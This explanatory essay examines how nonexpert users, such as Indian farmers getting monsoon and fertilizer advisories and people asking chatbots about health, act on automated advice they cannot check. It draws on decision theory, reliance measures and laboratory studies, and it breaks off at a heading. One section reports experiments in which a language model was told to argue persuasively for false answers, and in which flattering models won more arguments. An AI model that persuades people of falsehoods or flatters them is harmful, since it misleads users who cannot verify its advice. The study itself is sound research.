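# How nonexpert users act on automated advice they cannot verify

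## What it means to act on advice that cannot be checked

Automated advice is a recommendation or forecast that a system produces or sends without a person judging the individual case. Farmers get it through text messages and recorded calls, and pregnant women get it as health reminders. Almost anyone with a phone can now get it from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which runs on a language model, an AI system that generates text. Many of these people are nonexpert users, who have to decide what to do and bear the result but do not know enough to judge whether the advice is right. Some of them act on bad advice. Others ignore advice that would have helped, which is also a failure but leaves nothing that anyone would report.

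### The services and who uses them

The simplest automated advice comes by text message. An agriculture ministry or a charity might text every maize grower in a district "Soils in your area are acidic. Spread lime before you plant", or a fertilizer dose per acre. The same text goes to thousands of growers whose plots the sender has never seen. Maternal health programmes do much the same but time each message to the stage of pregnancy. A woman in her seventh month might get a text telling her to take her iron tablet every day, and to go to a clinic at once if she has a bad headache and blurred vision.

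For the 2025 monsoon season, the Indian government sent predictions of the local start of the rains to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to PIB, its press bureau. A farmer who reads that steady rain will begin in the third week of June can delay sowing so that the seed doesn't dry out in the ground. People without a smartphone can call voice hotlines. India's Bharat-VISTAAR, an AI platform that went live on 17 February 2026, takes calls on 155261, according to Tech Observer. A caller might ask when to spray and be told to wait until the rain has passed.

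A chatbot user starts the exchange, and the system composes a new answer. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes how this works in MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot in the state of Maharashtra. A farmer speaks or types a question in her own language. The software translates it if necessary, searches material from research institutes and the Department of Agriculture, and returns a short answer for her village or district, along with its source. *Farmer.Chat* (2024) presents a similar design, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system retrieves passages from documents, crop tables and videos, and a language model writes an answer from them. A farmer who asks about yellowing leaves might be told how much nitrogen to apply that week.

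KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in a February and March poll that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Sixteen percent of all adults had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor. When KFF (2026) polled again in May, 29% said they used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

Figures for farm advice usually measure reach or use, not whether farmers acted on the advice. AI-based weather advisories had reached about 52.8 million Indian farmers by August 2026, according to a minister's reply to parliament reported in IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers* (2026) (a crore is ten million). People downloaded MahaVISTAAR more than 3 million times within a few months. But reach is a poor guide to use. Kisan Sarathi, an Indian service that connects farmers with agricultural scientists, had 29.5 million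 registered farmers in June 2026 but had handled only 1.9 million queries in five years, or about one for every fifteen registered farmers, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). Bharat-VISTAAR had far fewer users, around 300,000, but they had sent 7.2 million queries, an average of 24 each. The minister also said that the government had not comprehensively assessed what these AI projects did for farming.

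### Why checking fails

A person who could work out the right dose of a medicine would have little need to ask for it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, argue that people looking for health information often lack the medical knowledge to verify a chatbot's answer, so their real decision may be whether to ask a chatbot at all. In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information. Among monthly users, 69% were confident, though their confidence is weak evidence of how well they would do on a test.

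Someone who cannot judge the advice could ask an expert, if one is available. Most countries have one extension agent, who traditionally advises farmers in person, for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. Experts are easier to reach for patients in the United States, where 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor. But the chatbot may well be the only source for people who turn to it because they cannot afford a doctor. Among AI health users, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000.

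Users who cannot check the advice itself can judge it only by the outcome, and outcomes are noisy. Suppose a fertilizer recommendation raises a farmer's yield by 10% on average, while rain and pests move her yield from year to year with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 30%. She follows the advice this season and compares the harvest with last year's, when she did not. If the two years are independent and the swings follow a bell curve, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 30 × √2, or about 42 percentage points. The harvest will then be worse in the season with the advice about 41 times in 100. To reduce the standard deviation of the comparison to 5 points, half the size of the effect, she would need to average 72 seasons with the advice and 72 without it, since 30 × √(2/72) = 5.

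A farmer could test the advice much better by comparing two strips side by side in one field, because both get the same rain. If soil and chance change each strip's yield by only 5%, two seasons are enough to tell whether the advice helps. But she has to leave one strip without the advice and start again with every new recommendation.

Outcomes also come late. Lime can take more than a season to show its benefit, and by then the farmer has changed many other things. Even a fast, clear outcome comes after the decision. A farmer in Chuzhou, China, reportedly followed a chatbot's spraying plan and saw the sesame wither within a day (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*).

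Even if outcomes were quick and clear, users still could not tell whether following the advice had made a difference. A woman may take her iron tablets and have a healthy baby, but many women who skip the tablets also have healthy babies, and nobody can observe the pregnancy she would have had without them.

### Credence goods and three grades of checkability

Economists have studied this problem in repair services. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term credence good for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. They were adding to Phillip Nelson's distinction between search goods, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and experience goods, whose quality buyers learn through use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine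 as an example of an experience good.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, an earlier survey of the field by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), traces the difficulty to what the customer can observe. If her car doesn't run after a repair, she knows that something went wrong. If it does, she still can't tell whether it needed the new engine she paid for or only a small adjustment. Advice has the same problem. A farmer advised to use too little pesticide will see that the pests are still there, but one advised to use too much will see them die and never learn that she wasted money. Users' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the advice they received was right. This limits what can be concluded from KFF's finding that 92% of people who asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers.

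The theory's standard models assume that the expert knows what the customer needs and may profit from lying about it. This assumption fits automated advice poorly. A free text service may gain nothing from recommending a wrong dose, but it also has no information about the individual field. Removing the motive to cheat would not prevent errors caused by that lack of information.

Nelson's and Darby and Karni's classes translate into three grades of advice:

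- *Checkable before acting.* A chatbot gives a shopkeeper the deadline for her tax return, and she can look it up with the tax office.
- *Checkable only afterwards.* The rains come in the forecast week or they do not.
- *Never checkable*, at least from one person's experience. The fertilizer dose on a single plot belongs here, and so does the iron tablet.

Whether and when advice can be checked depends on the user as much as on the message. An agronomist with a soil test can check advice about lime before anyone spreads it. A farmer who compares two strips can check a fertilizer dose afterwards, which she otherwise could never do. When users can check repeated advice from one source afterwards, they can also build up a record of how good that source is. In experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*,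 people came to rely more on a helpful assistant than on an unhelpful one only if they learned the correct answers.

### Four results and two measures

A user can follow advice or refuse it, and the advice can be right or wrong.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User follows it** | The user gains | The user suffers harm she could have avoided |
| **User refuses it** | The user misses a benefit | The user escapes harm |

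*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Overtrust here means relying on a source more than its accuracy warrants, and a single case of harm does not prove it. Someone who follows a source that is right nine times in ten will eventually receive wrong advice, but following the source may still have been a sensible policy.

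Counting how often people agree with advice is not enough to fill in the table, because some would have made the same choice anyway. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer, show the advice, then ask again. This design yields two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which are easier to remember as "repair rate" and "resistance rate". Chanda and colleagues (below) credit the measures to Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

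- Repair rate = initially wrong answers that the user corrects by taking right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers on which the advice was right.
- Resistance rate = initially right answers that the user keeps against wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers on which the advice was wrong.

Take an invented farmer who looks at ten photographs of leaves and decides for each whether to spray.

| Her first answer | Advice | Number of decisions | What she does |
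|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Switches in 4, stays wrong in 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Keeps her answer in 1, switches in 2 |
| Right | Right | 2 | Keeps her answer in both |

Her repair rate is 4/5, or 80%, and her resistance rate is 1/3, or 33%. Neither rate counts the two decisions on which she and the advice agreed. She goes from 5 right answers to 7, the same score she would have reached by following the advice every time. A user who could tell right advice from wrong would have scored 10. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies this design to language models, adds a ratio. It divides the repair rate by the share of initially right answers that the user abandons when the advice is wrong. Her ratio is 80/67, or 1.2. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to follow the advice would average 1, so she is hardly telling good advice from bad.

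Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians with a language model that cited its sources. Only 219 of the 736 decisions could show whether physicians corrected errors or resisted wrong advice. They corrected 110 of 171 errors (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%), so their rate of correcting errors was about 1.8 times their rate of accepting wrong advice. These physicians had the training to check the advice, so a patient could hardly be expected to do as well.

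The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, the repair rate was 76.9% and the resistance rate was 34.8%. When they judged that none did, the repair rate was 34.0% and the resistance rate was 92.0%. The physicians made those judgments themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference. Still, it raises doubts about the World Bank's remark that MahaVISTAAR displays its sources so that farmers know they can trust it.

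Outside the laboratory, there is usually no record of what people would have decided before they saw the advice, and often no agreed right answer, so evaluations count how many people acted on it. PIB reports that 31–52% of surveyed farmers adjusted sowing and land preparation to the monsoon forecasts, and IndiaAI, a government AI portal, cites an evaluation in which 60% of Farmer.Chat's users acted on its advice. Whether these percentages are good depends on how often the advice was right.

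### Trust, reliance and how to read a trial

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and the two can differ widely. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may not trust a system highly and still have to rely on it, as when a farmer has no one else to ask. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so surveys of trust are a poor substitute for observing behaviour directly.

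The best evidence on what people do with advice, and whether it helps them, comes from randomized trials. These trials choose at random who receives the advice, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the advice. The group without it shows what would have happened otherwise, which no single farmer can see. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered such a trial in Kenya, in which one group has Farmer.Chat on their phones and the intervention runs until the end of December 2026. Such trials normally average the results over everyone offered the service, including people who never open the app, so the average effect can be small even if the advice greatly helps those who use it.

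Many studies report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases where it happens divided by the number where it does not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 1 means no difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them. The odds are 0.67 and 0.61, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.91. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.69 to 1.20. Because that range includes 1, the experiment does not show whether explanations made people better or worse at catching errors. Large odds ratios are easy to misread. The model that Chanda and colleagues tested was right on 92.9% of questions when a citation supported its answer and on 65.8% when none did. The odds ratio is 6.76, but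 the first percentage is only 1.4 times the second.

Zhou and colleagues found that detailed warnings about AI's risks lowered trust in it for health information by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a generic disclaimer. Researchers often use this unit to compare studies with different scales. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. If trust follows a bell curve, the middle person in the warned group would trust AI about as much as someone at the 33rd percentile of the other group. The warnings did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone acted differently.

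## What decision theory says about following advice of unknown quality

A farmer who cannot check a piece of advice can still work out whether it is worth following by weighing how likely it is to be right against what she loses if it is wrong. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, expresses this as a simple rule. It also explains why she can follow advice for years and learn almost nothing about its quality.

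### The threshold for acting

A few wet days in June may be the start of the monsoon, or a false start followed by a dry spell that kills the seedlings. Suppose that planting into a false start costs a farmer L, and that waiting costs her C, whatever the weather then does, because it shortens her growing season. If the chance of a false start is p, planting costs her p × L on average. Planting is the better choice when

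p × L < C, or p < C/L.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Two farmers with the same forecast can have very different thresholds. Suppose each would lose 100 in a false start, but waiting costs the first farmer 20 and the second, whose crop needs a longer season, 50. If the chance of a false start is 30%, planting now has an expected loss of 30, so the model favors waiting for the first farmer and planting for the second.

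| | Average cost of planting | Cost of waiting | Threshold C/L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First farmer** | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 20 | 20% | Wait |
| **Second farmer** | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 50 | 50% | Plant |

The text "Do not plant yet" would cost the second farmer 20 on average, and "Plant now" would cost the first farmer 10. No single instruction suits both when the chance is between 20% and 50%. Below 20% both should plant, and above 50% both should wait, so a plain instruction would do no harm.

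Tests of real forecasts show a similar pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a system that produces probabilities with one that gives a single yes or no. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, the yes-or-no forecast had value only for users whose ratio of C to L was between 0.06 and 0.56, while the probabilities had value from 0.01 to 0.71. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the forecasts came from two different systems. For strong winds, the yes-or-no forecast also had value for a few users for whom the probabilities had none. But low ratios matter most in dangerous weather, because protection costs little compared with the damage. *GenCast* gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the typical range for severe events.

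The model assumes that each decision is independent. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds compounding losses and users who lose trust after repeated false alarms, and finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on the assumptions about compounding. A farmer who would have no seed left after a failed planting has to include that in L, which lowers her threshold.

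Many messages give no probability, so the user has to estimate the chance, q, that the advice is right. Suppose that, compared with what she would have done anyway, right advice leaves her better off by b and wrong advice leaves her worse off by h. Following the advice makes her better off on average when q × b is greater than (1 − q) × h, or equivalently when q is greater than h/(b + h). If a chatbot's spraying plan would save her $10 when right and kill a $300 crop when wrong, q has to be above 300/310, or 96.8%. If a wrong plan would cost her only $10, q has to be above 50%.

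### Why accurate probabilities can still mislead

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to farmers with any set of choices. It sets out the theory behind the monsoon forecasts that India's government sent out in 2025. It considers a forecaster who wants to help but doesn't know each farmer's land, seed or savings, and proves six propositions about what that forecaster should send and how to tell whether the forecast helped.

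Proposition 1 generalises the example of the two farmers. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, no farmer does worse on average with the probabilities than with a flat statement made from them, because the flat statement only discards information. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer who would lose her livelihood if the crop failed finds a 30% chance of a false start too risky, while a neighbour with a secure job outside farming can risk planting early.

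Proposition 2 is about people who take a forecast at face value. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) uses that phrase to mean comparing the stated probability directly with one's own threshold, without knowing how reliable the forecast is. Calibration is not enough for farmers who do this. In Aitken and colleagues' theory, they also drop what they already knew, because they believe the forecaster has taken it into account.

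Suppose false starts happen in 30% of years, and a forecaster sends "30%" every year. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the first farmer has learned to read the wind, which indicates a 10% chance of a false start in half of all years and a 50% chance in the other half. Using the wind alone, she plants in the 10% years, at an average cost of 10, and waits in the 50% years, at a cost of 20, for an overall average of 15. If she acts on the forecast instead, she waits every year and pays 20.

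Real forecasts can fail in this way. For one region of India, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June. But any farmer there knows whether it has already begun, and when Aitken and colleagues factored in that it had not, the chance was 42%. A farmer who gave up her own knowledge for the 9% forecast would be worse off than with no forecast.

Their guarantee therefore requires the forecast to be calibrated and to include everything that farmers believe it includes. If both conditions hold, nobody who takes the forecast at face value loses on average, though a farmer can gain only if it contains something she did not know that bears on a choice she has to make. Farmers who correctly combine the forecast with their own knowledge need neither condition, but doing so requires some idea of how reliable the forecast is. A chatbot can easily fail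 the second condition. A woman who asks about fertilizer may assume that the answer accounts for last week's flood in her district when the system has no record of it.

### Changed decisions as a test of advice

The other four propositions concern evaluation, and they count against the obvious method of comparing harvests or profits. According to Proposition 3, a single-season trial cannot, in general, measure a forecast's average value. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a forecast with an 80% chance of flooding, where precautions cost 20 and an unprotected farmer would lose 100 in a flood. Taking precautions saves 60 on average. But if no flood comes, the farmers who had the forecast end the season 20 worse off than those who did not. Adding more farmers to the trial only measures that difference of 20 more precisely. Evaluators would have to pool data from many seasons and regions.

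Proposition 4 shows that even long-run average income can be a misleading measure of a forecast's value. In the example that proves it, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in ten. With insurance, she would have 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Her wellbeing is the square root of her income, so each unit lost hurts more the poorer she is. Without a forecast, she does best uninsured, with an average income of 90 and average wellbeing of 9. A forecast warns of a 50% drought risk in one year out of five and correctly rules out drought in the other four, so she buys insurance only in the years with a warning. Her average income falls to 89.7 but her average wellbeing rises to 9.3, so an evaluator who looked only at income would wrongly conclude that the forecast had harmed her.

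Aitken and colleagues propose counting changed decisions instead. If a farmer always does what is best for her given her beliefs, and the forecast is sound, she will switch from planting to waiting only when waiting is better. So the number of farmers who change a decision after one forecast is, on average, a lower limit on the number who benefit from the service (Proposition 5). A test based on decisions is also at least as good at detecting a benefit as one based on payoffs, provided evaluators can measure every relevant decision (Proposition 6). This is because forecasts affect harvests only through what farmers do, and weather and pests then add noise.

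These results depend on strong assumptions. Farmers must choose what is best for them, and one farmer's choice must not affect another's income. The second assumption fails if a forecast persuades a whole district to grow the same crop and the price collapses. Most importantly, farmers must understand the forecast. Someone who reads "30% chance of a false start" as "rain on 30% of the fields" may well change her plans, and an evaluator would count her as having benefited. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that understanding varies with wording and context, which is why others have tested different ways of wording probabilities.

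The method also relies on the assumption that the advice is sound, but users who can't check the advice don't know whether it is. A changed sowing date is decent evidence of benefit if forecasters have tested the forecast's calibration against decades of rainfall records. Without such tests, a changed decision is much weaker evidence, because bad advice changes decisions too.

### Why one farmer cannot test her advice

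Farmers would find it hard to see even a 10% gain from advice in their own harvests, and the typical gain is smaller. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) reports that farm information sent by mobile phone in sub-Saharan Africa and India raised yields by 4% on average. If yields on similar plots differ with a standard deviation of 30%, a plot farmed with the advice will yield less than one farmed without it about 46 times in 100.

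A reliable test needs many plots. By the usual standards, it should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). On a bell curve, these requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, and the number of plots in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/4)² ≈ 880.

The comparison would need 880 plots with the advice and 880 without. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an 11.5% gain would need about 107 plots in each group. Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan (2019), in *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production*, found a gain of that size from text messages to Kenyan sugar cane growers, but no significant effect when they tried the same messages again. Since researchers with a control group can get such different results from two trials,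 a farmer with two plots has little hope of learning whether the advice works.

With side-by-side strips and noise of only 5%, about 25 pairs would be enough to detect a 4% gain. But even farmers who see a clear result may need years to profit from it. *The complexity of multidimensional learning in agriculture* (2024) reports on Kenyan farmers who could compare several combinations of seed and fertilizer on their own land. The comparisons showed clear yield gains and the farmers began to adopt what they had tried, but they could not tell from test-plot yields which combination would be profitable. Profits did not rise at first and may have fallen, then improved only gradually over six seasons as the farmers kept experimenting.

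People can also draw the wrong conclusions from noisy results. Several studies have found nearly all local fertilizer in East Africa to be good, but many farmers there believe it is fake or adulterated. *Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a belief can survive years of use. Good fertilizer in a bad season can give the same harvest as bad fertilizer in a good one, so farmers may blame the fertilizer for bad luck or their own mistakes. People can misjudge advice in the same way. For example, a farmer might think a recommendation is equally likely to add 4% to her yield or to add nothing. After a harvest 30% below her normal one, she should still put the chance that it works at 46%, so one bad year gives her little reason to give up on it.

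She needs evidence from outside her own farm. In *Restoring Trust*, Michelson, Magomba and Maertens (2024) gave farmers and sellers in randomly chosen Tanzanian markets test results showing that their local urea fertilizer was good. Farmers had not corrected their mistaken beliefs about the fertilizer from their own harvests, but after this one round of testing their beliefs improved and they bought and used more of it.

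### What fifty correct answers prove

Suppose a user has checked 50 of a chatbot's answers afterwards and found them all correct. If the chatbot's true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. An error rate of up to about 6% is therefore still compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut, known as the rule of three, to surgeons who have yet to see a disastrous complication: after n cases without one, the highest plausible risk is about 3/n. A user would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to bring the limit down to one error in a thousand.

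The rule gives an upper limit on the error rate, and treating it as a best guess leads people to underuse the advice. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire when used in decisions. For example, the spraying plan pays only if the chatbot is wrong less than 3.2% of the time, so a farmer who assumes a 6% error rate will refuse it. But if she began by treating every error rate as equally likely, her average estimate after 50 right answers would be 1 in 52, or about 2%, and the plan would be a good bet. The article also recommends using all prior knowledge. If she has heard that chatbots often get doses wrong for her crop, she should start from that, and the 50 right answers may not be enough to change her mind.

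A larger problem is that the rule holds only if the next question resembles the first 50. The answers a user can check are often the easy ones, such as a market price or a tax deadline, and getting those right is weak evidence that the system will get a pesticide dose right. Even a small change to a question can matter. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 medical cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and then on versions with added or altered details that should not have changed the recommendations. Every model did worse on the altered versions.

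### Deferring to a source that is usually right

Philosophers have a strong argument for doing what a better source recommends. Joseph Raz made it about authority in general in 1988, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of a farmer's yes-or-no questions and she alone would be right about 60%. If she always follows the chatbot, she is right 90% of the time. If she follows her own judgement on one question in five, without being able to tell which ones the chatbot gets wrong, she is right 84% of the time. Overruling the chatbot helps only if she can spot its mistakes, and if she could do that reliably, she would have little need for it.

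The argument assumes that the user knows which source is better. That is a strong assumption, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether a layperson can use the usual ways of judging experts' reliability to decide whom to trust when experts disagree.

A second difficulty is that the argument counts errors without considering how much harm each one does. If the chatbot in the spraying example is right 95% of the time, the farmer gains $10 in 95 cases out of 100 and loses $300 in the other five. She loses an average of $5.50 each time she follows the advice, so she would do better to ignore it even though it is nearly always right. Nonexperts can recognize some errors. In a well-known example from this debate, a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour, and the patient can reasonably conclude that the doctor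 has made a mistake. But a dose three times too high looks much like the correct one to someone who doesn't know the medicine.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) define deferring to an expert as preferring to use the expert's probabilities instead of your own for any decision you face, whatever the stakes. They prove that this is the same as expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Being right more often on average is a much weaker condition, since a source can meet it and still be worse than you on the one question where a mistake would ruin you. They also allow deference to be limited to certain subjects, so you can defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether food has spoiled.

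This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require perfection. *Local Trust* describes an adviser who is overconfident when she gives a 75% chance, and shows that you can do better by letting her decide than by deciding for yourself, whatever the payoffs. You take only the probabilities from the expert and apply them to your own costs. A bare instruction to plant relies instead on the sender's guess at your costs, so a good reason to trust someone's forecasts isn't necessarily a good reason to follow her instructions.

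The objection about rare, serious errors is therefore right about averages, but it does not justify ignoring advice in general, because going without it can also lead to serious errors. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate the possible actions in each case and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system. Doing nothing had that potential in 37% of cases. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the figures measure what could have happened if someone had followed the answers as complete advice, not what happened to patients. Still, for someone whose only alternative is to do nothing, even the worst of these systems seems the better choice.

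More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test that the patient needed. A patient who asks a chatbot instead of a doctor may therefore miss a test that the doctor would have ordered, whereas someone who would otherwise have done nothing is no worse off, unless the answer reassures her so much that she stops looking for help.

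## Laboratory experiments on whether people notice bad advice

Experimenters can decide in advance which advice will be wrong and then count how many people follow it. Jones and colleagues did this in four experiments in which people discussed puzzles with an AI adviser. The adviser was always right for some participants, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest.

### Five conversations with an AI adviser

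Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The students in the first three experiments got about half the questions right, which is what guessing would give. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and to be as persuasive as it could, even if the answer was false. The first four conversations gave the model a track record. In the fifth, it always argued for the answer the participant had not chosen, so anyone who switched was relying on it.

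In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation with the model, and the fifth question was one they felt unsure about. When the model had been right on all four earlier questions, 95% switched to its answer. The share fell to 80% when it had been right half the time and to 61% when it had been wrong every time. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, since unsure people often change their minds anyway. The 61% figure is still hard to justify, because on a question with two options, students could have used a model that was always wrong by choosing the opposite answer. They had noticed that this model was unreliable, rating its reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

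In the second experiment, 128 students never learned the correct answers, and the model's record made no difference. The model persuaded 90% of them after four right answers, 88% after a mixed record and 89% after four wrong ones.

In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned either to learn the correct answers or not to. The fifth question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Instead of having a conversation, about half of the students saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table shows how many students switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

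| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with correct answers shown** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, without them** | 38% | 48% |
| **Hint, with correct answers shown** | 25% | 6% |
| **Hint, without them** | 19% | 16% |

Outcome feedback cut the share of students misled by the bad adviser in conversation from 48% to 21%, but it raised the share misled by the good adviser's one mistake from 38% to 67%. Those students may have been reasonable to trust the good adviser. People in these experiments were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, so someone whose adviser has never erred has good reason to doubt herself. The gap between 38% and 48% without feedback could easily be chance, and it does not show that people prefer a bad adviser.

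Students without feedback resisted some errors. When the model disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet by the fifth question, students who had argued with the always-wrong model relied on it about as much as the others relied on theirs. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. A patient might likewise dismiss one odd answer from a chatbot and still believe its next answer.

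### What makes wrong advice convincing

In the third experiment, 42% of students gave up their correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. A text message with only the instruction "spread lime" is more like the hint, and a chatbot that explains why is more like the conversation. Chatbots may therefore be more likely than text messages to mislead people, although a ministry's name on a text message could make people trust it more than the students trusted the hint.

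Users' confidence in their own answers also affects how well they resist bad advice. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that people who were 50% confident in their answer were about as easy to talk into a false answer as into a true one, with a difference of 1 percentage point. At 90% confidence, the difference was 17 points. People who ask for advice are usually unsure, so they are the least protected against bad advice.

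Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the models than other students. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking did slightly better, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation. Models that flattered the participant in their first message were more likely to win the argument. The researchers adjusted for what the participant had written first, but they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause.

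The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. The researchers recruited US adults online, with an average age of 37, and 263 of them took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. All of them learned the correct answers. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time.

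But the human advisers were not experts. They had struggled with the same questions, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI, and one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a farmer would believe a chatbot over an agronomist.

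### From puzzles to practical decisions

Students lost nothing by being wrong about a billiard ball, and Jones and colleagues did not pay them for correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that people might judge advice better if more were at stake. The design may have inflated reliance in other ways too. The model's advice was meant to persuade, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose normally isn't. Participants also had to choose between two answers, so they could not put off the decision or ask a neighbour.

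In other respects, real users are worse off than the participants. Nobody tells a farmer the right answer a minute after she has decided, and a source that is wrong one time in twenty gives her far fewer errors to notice than one that is wrong every time. So the experiments' percentages probably don't apply to farms and clinics, but there is little reason to think people there could judge a source without learning how its advice turned out.

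Higher stakes may not solve the problem either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A farmer who could lose a harvest has a much stronger incentive than any laboratory can offer, but that incentive doesn't give the farmer the knowledge to check a dose.

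Many people also miss errors they could check. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 adults everyday tasks such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or booking a group dinner. Each person received three plans from an AI assistant, two of which broke a requirement listed beside the answer. One plan, for example, had a door lock arriving in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Finding the mistakes took no expertise, yet people accepted 39% of the flawed plans unchanged.

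When the assistant first asked participants two questions about their preferences, they accepted 52% of the flawed plans. They also accepted more of the sound plans, 76% compared with 61% without the questions, so the questions made people more accepting in general but no better at telling good plans from bad. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds reading instead of 81. They accepted flawed plans more often when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). A good adviser has to ask questions, so this side effect is hard to avoid.

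People's accounts of their own habits were a poor guide to their behavior. Of the 180 participants, 143 said that they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI. The tasks were imaginary purchases, and some people may check more carefully when they spend their own money. But a small pilot suggests that the main experiment used errors that were easier to notice. Of 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error, although opening a source would have revealed it. A wrong fertilizer dose would be a factual error.

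### Judging medical answers

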